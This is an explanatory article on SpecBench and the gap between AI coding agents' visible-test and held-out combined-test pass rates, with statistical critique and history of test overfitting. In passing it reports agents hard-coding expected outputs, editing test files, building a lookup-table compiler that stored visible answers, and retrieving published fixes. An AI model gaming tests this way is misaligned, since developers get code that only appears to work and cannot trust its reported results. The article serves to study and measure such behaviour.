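# The gap between visible tests and held-out feature-combination tests in AI code generation

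## Visible tests, held-out tests and the gap between them

An AI coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps, using tools such as a terminal. Developers have such agents build whole programs, and when a program is too long for anyone to read through, automated tests become the main check on it. Some of these tests are visible to the agent, which can run them any number of times and use the results to improve its code. Others are held out, so the agent never sees them and they are used only to score the finished program. Agents' programs often pass a larger share of the visible tests than of the held-out ones, and the gap is the difference between these two pass rates.

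*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark for one form of this gap. Its visible tests exercise one feature of a program at a time, and its held-out tests combine the same features. The group, from the company Weco AI, named the difference between the two results the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving the goal the score stands for, or while undermining that goal. The name therefore implies a cause that the size of the difference alone cannot establish. A program might fail a held-out test because the agent stored the answers to the visible tests, because it wrote each feature without regard to the others, because making the features work together is hard, or because the held-out test requires something nobody had stated.

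### Specifications, tests and the agent's loop

A specification is the written description of what a program must do. It is usually prose, which a computer cannot check directly, so developers write tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on checking software that agents produce, divides a test into an input and a judgement of whether the output is correct. For a sorting function, the input might be the list 3, 1, 2, and the judgement that the output must equal 1, 2, 3. The judgement can be wrong, in which case a correct program fails. A unit test checks one small piece of a program, such as a single function. A test suite is a collection of tests, and the pass rate is the share of the suite that a program passes, so a program that passes 45 of 50 tests has a pass rate of 0.9, or 90%.

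Coding agents run tests as they work. Anthropic's guide to one widely used agent, *How Claude Code works*, gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them and runs the suite again. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, works. At each step the model either writes a reply to the user or requests a tool call, such as a terminal command. The software around the model runs the command, appends the output to the text the model has received so far, and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model stops requesting tools.

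The model receives a failing test as text and can act on it, but it gets no such text about a defect that no visible test covers. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports an example from one model on one benchmark. All 55 programs that entered a revision step had already passed every visible test. The step changed none of them, and five then failed hidden tests. More rounds of revision would not have helped, because there were no visible failures to fix.

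Agents also write their own tests, and passing those is weak evidence too. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in successive stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own last test run passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the benchmark's hidden tests for the new feature, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing.

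A finite test suite only samples the required behaviour. A function that adds two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, about 18 quintillion, and a test suite will try perhaps a dozen. Developers choose inputs they hope are representative and rely on the program treating similar inputs alike. This is often reasonable for ordinary code, but it fails when two inputs look similar to the tester and the program handles them differently. For example, one URL checker in the security study passed all its visible tests but failed on addresses with deeply nested subdomains, user information before the host name, or encoded punctuation.

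Combinations make the sampling problem worse. A program with n features has n single features to test, n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and 2^n − n − 1 combinations of two or more features. Four features give 11 such combinations, and twenty give 1,048,555. Many of these will be meaningless or trivial in any real program, but a suite with one test per feature leaves most of them untested. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that in large programs, the internal interfaces and the rules that several components share multiply much faster than the feature tests do.

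### The gap, with a small example

Let c be the finished program, s_val(c) its pass rate on the visible tests and s_test(c) its pass rate on the held-out tests. (The subscript "val" is there because SpecBench's name for the visible tests is validation tests.) The gap is

Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c)

Both rates lie between 0 and 1, so Δ lies between −1 and 1. Multiplied by 100, it is a number of percentage points.

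A small SQL database, a program that stores tables and answers queries about them, might have four visible tests, one for each of four keywords in the SQL query language. SELECT chooses what to return, JOIN matches rows of one table with rows of another, GROUP BY gathers rows that share a value, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition. These four tests are single-feature tests because each targets one keyword and keeps the rest of the query as simple as possible. The query may still need other keywords. A test of HAVING, for example, has to contain a SELECT and normally a GROUP BY.

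A held-out test then uses all four in earnest. One table lists employees with a department number: Ana and Ben in department 1, Cleo in department 2. A second table gives the departments' names, Sales and Legal. The query requests the name and headcount of every department with more than one employee:

```
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees JOIN departments
  ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
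GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1
```

The query should return a single row, (Sales, 2). Suppose the agent wrote separate code for each keyword, and its GROUP BY code looks up column names only in the query's first table. That was enough to pass the visible GROUP BY test, which used only one table. Here the grouping column comes from the joined table, so the lookup fails and the query ends in an error, even though every piece of code passes its own test.

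If the held-out suite has four queries of this sort and the program gets one right, then s_val = 4/4 = 1, s_test = 1/4 = 0.25, and Δ = 0.75, a gap of 75 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but Zhao and colleagues inspected an agent-written database with this same fault. It scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points.

Because Δ is a difference, it doesn't show how high the two pass rates are. A program that does nothing fails both suites and has a gap of zero. On SpecBench's C compiler task, some agents produced compilers that did not work at all, and these had the smallest gaps. A gap of 20 points can mean 100% on the visible tests and 80% on the held-out tests, or 30% and 10%. A high score on both suites doesn't prove a program correct either, because the held-out suite is also finite. Zhao and colleagues say that a small gap shows only that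 the program handles the combinations their tests cover.

### How SpecBench is built

In each SpecBench task, the agent receives a specification in ordinary language, stub code that names the required functions but doesn't implement them, and the visible test suite. It writes code, runs the visible tests and revises, within a fixed limit on steps. An outer search loop repeatedly requests new versions of the program and selects which ones to keep. When the limit is reached, the held-out suite scores the version that the search loop returned.

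The benchmark has 30 tasks in C, Python and Go. All of them are systems programs, the kind of software that other software runs on, such as interpreters, compilers, emulators, network protocols and databases. Each task comes with a reference program that passes both test suites, and the size of the task is measured by that program's lines of code. The smallest task is a parser for JSON, a common text format for data, at about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel at about 110,000.

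| Task | Language | Reference program (lines) | Visible tests | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON parser | Python | 1,500 | 45 | 178 |
| Build tool (GNU Make) | Python | 20,000 | 159 | 102 |
| C compiler | C | 50,000 | 46 | 299 |
| Operating system kernel | C | 110,000 | 36 | 38 |

Zhao and colleagues report totals of 1,779 visible and 2,783 held-out tests, but the 31 rows in their task list add up to 1,733 and 2,749. This small discrepancy does not affect the design.

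The number of visible tests does not grow with program size. Tasks under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average and tasks over 25,000 lines have 54, although the average reference program goes from 5,100 lines to 45,600. Small tasks therefore have about ten visible tests per thousand lines, and large tasks have about one. An agent building a large SpecBench program gets far less guidance from its tests and has to rely more on the specification.

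The comparison between the two suites assumes that the held-out tests add no requirement beyond those in the specification and the visible tests. If the specification requires JOIN and GROUP BY and says that people will use them together, the held-out tests can include a query with both, even if the agent has never seen one. SpecBench's specifications state that the finished system will face end-to-end use in which features interact. Under this assumption, a program that meets the specification passes both suites, so one that passes the visible suite but fails the held-out suite does not meet the specification, and its visible score overstates its quality. In the terms of the reward-hacking literature, s_val is the proxy, which the agent can raise, and s_test stands in for the true objective.

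The reference program supports part of this premise. It passes both suites, so they are compatible, but this does not show that the specification requires everything the held-out tests check. Where the specification leaves a behaviour open, the reference program could pass a test because its author happened to choose the same behaviour as the test's author. To establish the premise, one has to compare each held-out test with the specification, and for some tasks, including the C compiler, there is room for doubt. Even where the premise holds, a failed held-out test shows only that the program does not do what the specification requires. Zhao and colleagues go further and write that a positive gap "reflects the agent gaming the proxy", which is a claim about the cause of the failure.

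### Three kinds of held-out testing

Researchers use the words "held-out" and "hidden" for quite different arrangements, and a gap means something different in each.

The simplest arrangement is to hold out some tests of the same kind as the visible ones. If the visible tests check a sorting program on five lists, the held-out tests check it on five others. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the held-out ones has fitted the examples it was developed on, in the extreme case by storing their answers. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used held-out unit tests this way. It put agents in a setting where they could easily cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs or editing the test files, and tried several ways of catching them. A language model judge caught the clear cases well, and the held-out tests improved on it very little.

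*AgentSWE* (2026), which has coding agents build and improve other AI agents, provides a purer example. In its optimisation tasks, the version the coding agent finally selected gained 13.1 points on the cases available during development and 1.8 points on held-out cases, averaged over five benchmarks. Both sets came from one pool, so there is no reason to think the held-out cases were harder. Most of the apparent gain came from fitting the development cases, or from picking whichever version happened to do well on them.

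SpecBench's held-out tests are combined tests, each of which needs two or more specified features to work together. The toy database described earlier stored no answers and would pass any number of new single-feature queries, so its gap would be zero if the held-out tests were of that kind. With combined tests, its gap is 75 points. This sensitivity makes the design attractive, because people who use a database do write queries that combine JOIN and GROUP BY. It also makes the result harder to interpret, because combined tests are both unseen and more demanding than the visible tests, and the pass rate doesn't show which difference caused the program to fail.

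Zhao and colleagues tried both arrangements in an earlier study, included as an appendix to their paper. For a set of algorithm problems, the agent optimised its score on a limited sample of test instances, and the researchers then scored it on the full set, which amounts to fresh tests of the same kind. For graphics-processor code, the agent optimised the speed of a single routine in isolation, and the researchers then measured the speed of a complete training run that used the routine. The agent's score rose without any real gain in 46.8% of the algorithm runs and 73.8% of the graphics-processor runs. The two settings differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of combining parts.

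A benchmark can also hold out entire tasks. The agent then writes a new program for each task, and evaluators compare its average score on public tasks with its average score on private ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this to address a different problem, contamination, in which a benchmark's problems or solutions were in the model's training data. For a model m, it defines an inflation gap as score(m, public) − score(m, matched control). It considers the best control to be a private mirror, a set of tasks collected by the same procedure as the public ones but never released. The formula looks much like SpecBench's, but it describes a model and its past exposure, whereas Δ describes a single finished program. Zhao and colleagues warn against confusing the two, because SWE-Bench Pro also has a "validation" split, but its two halves contain different tasks.

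Some well-known benchmarks have hidden tests but no gap to measure, because they have no visible pass rate. SWE-bench gives a model a bug report or feature request from an open-source project and scores the resulting change with tests from that project. The model sees none of those tests, as OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, so there is only a held-out pass rate.

### The origin in automated program repair

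The idea of scoring code on tests that its maker did not have predates coding agents and comes from research on automated program repair, in which software fixes bugs in other software. GenProg, a typical repair tool of the early 2010s, took a faulty program and a test suite, generated small random edits, ran the tests on each edited version, and built new candidates from those that passed more tests. It stopped when a candidate passed every test or time ran out. Most published evaluations then counted the bug as fixed if the patched program passed the same tests that had guided the search.

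In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues used separate tests to repair programs and to score the repairs. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs, which students had submitted as homework in an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor had written one from the assignment's requirements. The researchers generated the other with KLEE, a tool that analysed the instructor's solution and produced inputs to exercise every branch of it. They gave the instructor's suite to two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, and kept the KLEE suite for scoring. They borrowed terms from machine learning, calling the instructor's suite training data and the KLEE suite held-out data.

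Every patch the tools returned passed all the training tests, by construction, but the median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests, a gap of 25 percentage points. Smith and colleagues described such patches as overfitting to the training tests, and "test overfitting" has since become the usual term for code that passes the tests it was developed against but fails other tests of the same requirement. Less thorough training suites led to more overfitting. When a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, the tools were more likely to break working behavior than to fix a fault.

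The students also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than the students. The students had never seen the instructor's tests, and the grading system had told them only how many they passed. Overfitting by a first-year student, or by a program that makes random edits, can be explained without assuming an attempt to cheat, and the same may be true of a gap in an agent's work. The experiment also differs from SpecBench in what it held out. Programs that find the median of three numbers or count syllables have hardly any features to combine, so the second suite just tested the same small requirement further.

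In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models, and they explicitly trace it to the 2015 paper. Because bug reports seldom come with a test, they had a model write one, then checked whether code that passed it also passed the project's real tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the model-written test and 50 of those failed the real ones, an overfitting rate of 21.8%. When the model was allowed to revise patches that had failed the model-written test, 22 more passed it, but 14 of those failed the real tests, which raised the overall rate to 25.5%. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that poor model-written tests may account for some of the overfitting.

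Their overfitting rate is easy to confuse with SpecBench's gap. The rate is the share of programs that fail at least one hidden test, among those that pass the visible test. The gap is the difference between a single program's pass rates on visible and held-out tests. A program that passes all its visible tests and 99 of 100 held-out tests counts as a full case of overfitting in the rate, but its gap is only one percentage point.

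## What SpecBench measured and how firm its figures are

Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench about 2,000 times with eight language models. Scores on the visible tests were almost always close to 100%, while scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The largest gaps between the two occurred in large programs, and models that did better on a general-knowledge exam had smaller gaps on average. The program-size finding is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests, and the finding about model capability is even weaker.

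### The runs

Zhao and colleagues used three harnesses, which are the software around an agent's model. OpenAI's Codex ran GPT-5.2-Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.6. OpenCode, an open-source harness that accepts models from many companies, ran six others: DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. They combined each harness with three search strategies, which are rules for choosing which version of the program to develop next.

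| Harness and model | Hours | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, six models | 929 | 800 | $1,611 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 873 | 596 | $30,192 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 754 | 516 | $1,655 |
| Sum of these rows | 2,556 | 1,912 | $33,458 |
| Total given in the paper | 2,739 | 2,046 | $38,904 |

The rows fall short of the paper's total by 134 runs, 183 hours and $5,446, or about $41 per missing run. Codex runs cost $51 on average and other runs $2 to $3, so most of the missing runs were probably Codex runs. The missing runs make up under 7% of the total, too few to change the main results unless they were concentrated in a few tasks.

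Codex runs cost 16 times as much as Claude Code runs, although both lasted about an hour and a half on average. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to higher prices per token, the unit of text that AI companies charge for. But on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, where the two pairings of model and agent have nearly equal scores, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code costs more, at $3.17 against $0.85. So either Claude Code did much less work per run in SpecBench, or the recorded costs are incomplete. If it did less work, the two agents' gaps between visible and held-out tests reflect different amounts of work.

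Each step, meaning one call to the coding agent by the search loop, had a limit of 10 minutes, or 20 minutes for compiler tasks. Zhao and colleagues' published code offers runs of 5, 10, 25 or 50 steps. The average run took about 80 minutes, enough for eight full 10-minute steps. The JSON parser and the operating system kernel had the same limit per step, so some of the gap on large programs may come from lack of time. The agents had time to pass the visible tests, but the kernel has only 36 of those, and passing them takes far less than a complete kernel. More steps did not reliably close the gap, but that does not show whether longer steps would.

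Zhao and colleagues write that every model could saturate the visible tests on every task, but some individual runs fell short. Some C compilers did not work at all, and one that did work passed only 53% of the visible tests. On average, though, visible scores were so close to 100% that the gap nearly equaled the held-out failure rate. For example, a program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out tests has a gap of 38 points and a held-out failure rate of 40%. The results on size and capability would therefore look much the same if they were based on held-out scores alone. A developer who had only the visible scores could not have told the good programs from the bad.

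### Program size

In the abstract, Zhao and colleagues write that the gap "grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size". In the body of the paper the figure is 27 points, and it describes the 90th percentile of runs. The 90th percentile is the value that nine runs in ten stay below, so the slope describes how bad the worst tenth of runs gets. With L for the number of lines in the reference program, the fitted line has the form

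90th-percentile gap ≈ a + 27 × log₁₀(L)

where a is a constant. Doubling the program's size adds 27 × log₁₀(2), or about 8 points. Going from the smallest task to the largest, a factor of 73, adds about 50.

A line fitted to the 90th percentile can rise steeply while the typical run stays the same. Suppose an agent attempts a small task 20 times and a task ten times larger another 20 times. On both tasks, 17 of the programs have a gap of 10 points. The other three have gaps of 15 points on the small task and 42 on the large one. The 90th percentile rises by 27 points, from 15 to 42, but the median is 10 both times. The mean rises from 10.8 to 14.8. The real pattern was probably less extreme than this invented example, since Zhao and colleagues report that the average gap also grew with size. But the slope they quote is for the 90th percentile, so it does not mean that a program ten times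 larger will have a gap 27 points wider.

The largest gap SpecBench measured was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. A gap of 100 points means that a program passed every visible test and no held-out test, and a single run could produce that maximum. The 21-point maximum is more informative because it covers every run on the nine small tasks, which is nearly 600 runs if they were spread evenly over all the tasks. One of the paper's firmer findings is that severe gaps occurred only in programs of 10,000 lines or more.

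The slope is less firm. Its R² is 0.21, so program size accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some small tasks have difficult interactions between features, while some large ones divide neatly into parts.

R² also allows a rough estimate of the slope's uncertainty. For a straight line fitted to n points, the ratio of the slope to its standard error is

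t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where r is the square root of R², here 0.46. If the line was fitted to one 90th-percentile value for each of the 31 tasks in the paper's list, t is about 2.8 and the standard error about 10 points. The 95% interval for the slope then runs from about 7 points to about 47. Several tasks have the same size, however, and there are only 14 distinct sizes. With one value per size, the standard error is about 15 points and the interval includes zero. A fit to all 2,000 runs would give a much smaller standard error, but a misleading one, because the 60 or so runs on each task share a specification and a set of tests and are not independent. To narrow the estimate, researchers would need more tasks, and more runs on the same tasks would help little.

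Large tasks also differ from small ones in ways other than size. Seven of the nine tasks under 10,000 lines are in Python, while of the nine with 25,000 lines or more, eight are in C and one is in Go. C programmers manage memory by hand, and one mistake can crash the whole program, so a combined test in C might fail for reasons unrelated to the number of features. Large tasks also have fewer visible tests per thousand lines. They typically have fewer held-out tests too, with a median of 63 compared with 92 for small tasks. The average is similar for both groups, but the C compiler's 299 tests raise it for the large tasks. Scores from smaller test suites are noisier, and noise alone raises a 90th percentile, though only by a point or two for most tasks.

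Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the rapid growth of interfaces and shared rules in large programs. This is plausible, but the comparison cannot separate that effect from those of language, time per line and tests per line. A direct test would hold these three factors constant and vary the number of features, for example by having agents build the same database with four, eight and sixteen SQL keywords.

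"Code size" also refers to the size of the reference program, and the agent's own program can be far smaller or larger. The reference program for the C compiler task has 50,000 lines. One agent wrote a working but incomplete compiler of 7,900 lines for that task, and Opus 4.6, under human supervision, had earlier produced a C compiler of 186,000 lines outside the benchmark. The fitted line rises by 37 points between those two sizes, although both programs attempt the same job. A developer therefore can't use the slope to decide how far to distrust an agent's program based on its length.

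### Model capability

Zhao and colleagues plotted each model's mean gap against its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 covering 57 subjects, from law to chemistry. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller gaps, but even the strongest models had gaps above zero.

MMLU is a poor measure for this purpose because it does not require a model to write software. Leading models had also reached about 90% by 2024, so the remaining differences between them are small and partly reflect errors in the exam's answer key. Zhao and colleagues call MMLU a coarse proxy. They had a measure of coding ability available, since they used SWE-bench scores to divide the models into stronger and weaker ones when they sorted failures by type.

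The trend also rests on only eight models, and it mixes the effect of the model with that of the harness. GPT-5.2-Codex ran only in Codex, Opus 4.6 only in Claude Code, and the other six only in OpenCode. Any difference between Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 could therefore come from the model, the harness, or how well the two fit together. The choice of harness can have a substantial effect. When Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code of 48 social science papers, GPT-5.4 did better in OpenCode than in Codex, its developer's own harness. Comparisons among the six models in OpenCode are cleaner. SpecBench's published code can also run Claude models in OpenCode, and running Opus 4.6 there as well would have helped separate the two effects.

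Claude Code's results are hard to reconcile with a simple trend of smaller gaps in more capable models. It ran Opus 4.6, one of the most capable models in the study, yet its gap was between 43 and 48 points under all three search strategies. Its visible scores were also nearly the same under each. If these figures are its mean over all tasks, either the weaker models averaged well above 45 points or Opus 4.6 is an exception to the trend.

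The worst-case figure for small tasks makes the average even more surprising. Since no run on a task under 10,000 lines had a gap above 21 points, Claude Code can have averaged at most 21 on those nine tasks. To reach 43 points over all 31 tasks, with each counted equally, its average on the other 22 must have been at least

(31 × 43 − 9 × 21) / 22 = 52 points

and to reach 48 it must have been at least 59. For comparison, the median gap on the C compiler task, which produced some of the most extreme failures in the study, was 55 points among runs with the AIDE search strategy. An average this high across 22 tasks is possible. It is also possible that the harness comparison covers fewer tasks than the capability comparison, or gives more weight to the large ones. In that case the 43 to 48 points should not be set beside the per-model averages at all.

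The same group's earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, is a further reason for caution. It tested three models with a single agent design, so differences between harnesses did not affect the results. On GPU code, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of visible gains without real gains, at 84.0%, and GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest, at 70.5%. On algorithm problems, Opus had the lower rate of the two, at 33.3% compared with 55.7%. The algorithm figures come from only ten problems and are noisy (±13.1 points for Opus), but they don't support a single ranking of models across kinds of task.

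It would not be surprising if the gap shrank as models became more capable. Visible scores were nearly equal, so a smaller gap means that a model passed more of the harder held-out tests, as stronger models do on most benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues write that less capable models "tend to reward hack more", but weaker models that tried just as honestly and failed more often would produce the same plot.

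### Sampling error in a single score

The SQL database task has 15 visible and 11 held-out tests, the fewest of any task. Each held-out test is therefore worth 9 percentage points. The program described earlier, which passed every visible test and 35% of the held-out ones, must have passed about four of the 11. (Four of 11 is 36%, so either the rounding was loose or that program faced a suite of a different length. Seven of 20 would give exactly 35%.)

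If the 11 tests are treated as a random sample of all the combined queries that users might write, the standard error of the score is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 11) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points. The 95% interval for the pass rate on all such queries runs from roughly 15% to 65%. A perfect score on 15 visible tests is not exact either, since a program that passes only 82% of simple queries would still pass 15 in a row about one time in twenty. The program's gap of 65 points is almost certainly real, but its size is very uncertain.

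The program failed about seven of the 11 tests, and sampling error matters only for claims that go beyond those tests. The tests are not a random sample, because the test writers chose them, perhaps favouring queries likely to expose faults. The formula also assumes that tests fail independently, but a single fault in looking up column names can break several queries at once. If every pair of test results has a correlation of 0.2, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3, and the standard error rises from 14 points to 25.

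Most SpecBench tasks have longer suites. The standard errors below assume independent tests and a pass rate of 50%, where the error is largest.

| Task | Held-out tests | Value of one test (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database | 11 | 9.1 | 15 |
| Ray tracer | 23 | 4.3 | 10 |
| Operating system kernel | 38 | 2.6 | 8 |
| JSON parser | 178 | 0.6 | 4 |
| C compiler | 299 | 0.3 | 3 |

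A 10-point gap is thus fairly well measured on the C compiler task, but on the SQL task it could come from one query failing by chance. Elsewhere in the paper, the SQL task has a gap of 35 points under the standard visible tests, compared with 65 for the inspected program. For single programs with perfect visible scores, that difference is about three tests, and so is the drop from 35 to 9 points that Zhao and colleagues observed on this task after making some combined tests visible.

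Repeated runs differ by much more than the sampling error from the tests. On the C compiler task, that error is only about 3 points, but the gaps of the AIDE runs ranged from 0 to 99. A reliable average therefore needs many runs of each combination of model, task and search strategy. If the runs were spread evenly, Codex had about six per combination and Claude Code between five and six, but each of the six OpenCode models had fewer than two. Those six models supply most of the data points in the capability trend.

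Averaging over tasks reduces the noise but does not remove it. If an agent's gaps vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the mean over 31 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points as an estimate for similar tasks. The difference between 43 and 48 points for Claude Code's search strategies is no larger than that. All the strategies faced the same tasks, which removes some of the noise from the comparison, but 5 points is still too little to rank them. But sampling error is far too small to explain a gap of 43 points if the programs really performed equally well on both suites.

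### Replications and newer models

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication of SpecBench, no revised version of the paper, and no published gap for any model released since May. Later papers cite SpecBench, including *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, describes SpecBench's gap as one "that widens with code size" but does not mention the percentile. A replication would not be difficult, because the published code accepts other models, repeats runs with different random seeds, and records both scores after every step.

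The newest results on cheating by coding agents measure how often agents cheat, rather than the gap between visible and held-out tests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests agents in 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, while models from several other companies exceeded 10%. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives much higher figures. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* lists 11% for Opus 5.5, the best result, and 78% for Grok. The two benchmarks give different rates even for the same model, so they depend heavily on the scenarios and on what counts as cheating.

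Neither rate can be converted into a SpecBench gap, because a model could have a cheating rate near zero and still have a large gap. The inspected SQL database had a gap of 65 points without any deliberate cheating.

Highly capable models also take shortcuts. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, examined records of Opus 4.8 solving tasks from SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of its successes the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked the project's version history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These figures concern access to published answers, not combining features, so they neither confirm nor contradict SpecBench's capability trend. Whether the gap has narrowed in models released since May will remain unknown until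 someone runs them on SpecBench.

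## Splitting the gap into its possible sources

SpecBench's held-out tests are unseen and also combine features, and a program can lose points for either reason. Separating the two requires pass rates for four kinds of test: visible single-feature, visible combined-feature, held-out single-feature, and held-out combined-feature. SpecBench reports only the first and last.

| | Single-feature tests | Combined tests |
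|---|---|---|
| Visible | V1: close to 100% | Vc: no separate score |
| Held-out | H1: no score | Hc: varies widely |

V1 and Hc are the rates called s_val and s_test earlier. H1 is the pass rate on new single-feature tests. For example, if the visible GROUP BY test counts employees per department, a new one might add up sales per month. A program that passes the first and fails the second has a fault unrelated to combining features. Researchers could measure H1 by writing such tests and running them on the saved programs, without running any agent again.

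Vc is harder to obtain because a combined test counts as visible only if the agent had it during development, and an agent that has it may write a different program. Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible suites. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They report only the gap, so the pass rate on the added tests is unknown.

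### Earlier attempts to separate the two causes

Researchers in image recognition met the same difficulty. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard image collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could. On the new test set for ImageNet, the larger collection, classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Developers had tuned these classifiers on the old test images for years, which could explain the loss, but the new images might also have been harder. The researchers wrote that for a single classifier it was "unclear how to disentangle" the two.

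To check whether tuning caused the drop, Recht and colleagues compared many classifiers. The newer ones had been tuned more, so they should have lost more accuracy on the new test if tuning were the cause, but they tended to lose less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Their method relies on classifiers with clearly different scores on the old test, so it would work poorly on SpecBench, where nearly all visible scores are close to 100%.

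In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) chained 1,200 pairs of school maths problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. They also gave the models each altered second problem on its own, which amounts to an unseen single-part question. Most models did about as well on these as on the published originals, so leaked test answers were not a major cause of the failures on chained problems.

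For a coding benchmark, the main difficulty is writing new single-feature tests that are no harder than the visible ones. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, built a comparable suite for the instructions that control an AI agent. Each branch of the agent's decision rules had one visible test. The hidden tests included rewordings, boundary cases such as an order exactly at the refund limit, and pairs of inputs whose outputs had to differ in a particular way. In successful runs, the average hidden pass rate was 97% for first versions and 78% after the specification changed. The loss on unseen tests can thus be small or large, but part of it may come from the boundary cases, which are probably harder than the main tests. A cleaner method is to write one pool of single-feature tests and split it at random into a visible half and a held-out half.

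### The arithmetic

The split below is an original analysis and does not come from the SpecBench paper. Adding and subtracting H1 divides the gap into two terms:

Δ = V1 − Hc = (V1 − H1) + (H1 − Hc)

The first term compares seen and unseen tests of the same kind, so it measures test overfitting. The second compares unseen single-feature tests with unseen combined tests, so it measures the loss from combining features. One could also split the gap as (V1 − Vc) + (Vc − Hc), but Vc would usually be measured on a different program.

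Ahmed and colleagues give a small example of the first kind of loss. According to a bug report for Django, a Python framework for websites, its admin pages displayed JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double. A model wrote a test with one simple value and revised its code until the test passed. The project's real test also checked that the page would display a value unchanged if it could not be written as JSON, but the revised code displayed a placeholder instead. The code failed on an input missing from its visible test, even though only one feature was involved.

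The second term divides again. A combined test that needs four features fails if any one of them fails. If each feature works 90% of the time and the failures are independent, all four work together 0.9⁴ = 65.6% of the time, even if combining them causes no trouble of its own. This expected rate is the conjunction baseline. Hosseini and colleagues used the two-part version, multiplying a model's accuracy on the first question by its accuracy on the second. Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CODEWALK*, used the general version for tasks in which a model must repair several bugs at once. For k features, the second term becomes

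H1 − Hc = (H1 − H1^k) + (H1^k − Hc)

Here H1 − H1^k is the conjunction loss, which comes from needing k parts to work at once. The remainder, H1^k − Hc, is the loss the baseline does not explain, including any further failure of the features to work together.

Suppose a program passes all its visible tests, 90% of new single-feature tests and 50% of the held-out combined tests, each of which needs four features. Its gap is 50 points. Test overfitting accounts for 100 − 90 = 10 points. If the features failed independently, the program would pass 0.9⁴ ≈ 65.6% of the combined tests, so the conjunction loss accounts for 90 − 65.6 = 24.4 points. The remainder is 65.6 − 50 = 15.6 points.

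The conjunction loss and the overfitting both come from faults within single features that the visible tests missed, and both would be zero if H1 were 100%. In this example, such faults account for 34.4 of the 50 points. A 10% fault rate causes many more failures when each test needs four features than when each needs one.

The result depends heavily on H1. Every row below has V1 = 100%, Hc = 50% and k = 4, so SpecBench would report the same 50-point gap for each.

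| H1 | Test overfitting (points) | Conjunction loss (points) | Remainder (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 95% | 5 | 13.5 | 31.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 24.4 | 15.6 |
| 84% | 16 | 34.2 | −0.2 |
| 80% | 20 | 39.0 | −9.0 |

In the first row, the program handles every feature correctly on its own and fails only when features are combined. In the fourth row, the program fails on combinations no more often than expected from the faults in its individual features. A developer would fix these two programs quite differently.

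A program that only looks up stored answers passes every visible test and fails every new one, whether single-feature or combined, so V1 = 100% and H1 = Hc = 0. The whole 100-point gap is in the first term. SpecBench's lookup-table C compiler, which scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones, would almost certainly split this way. By contrast, the toy database with the faulty GROUP BY lookup has H1 = 100%, and its whole 75-point gap is in the remainder.

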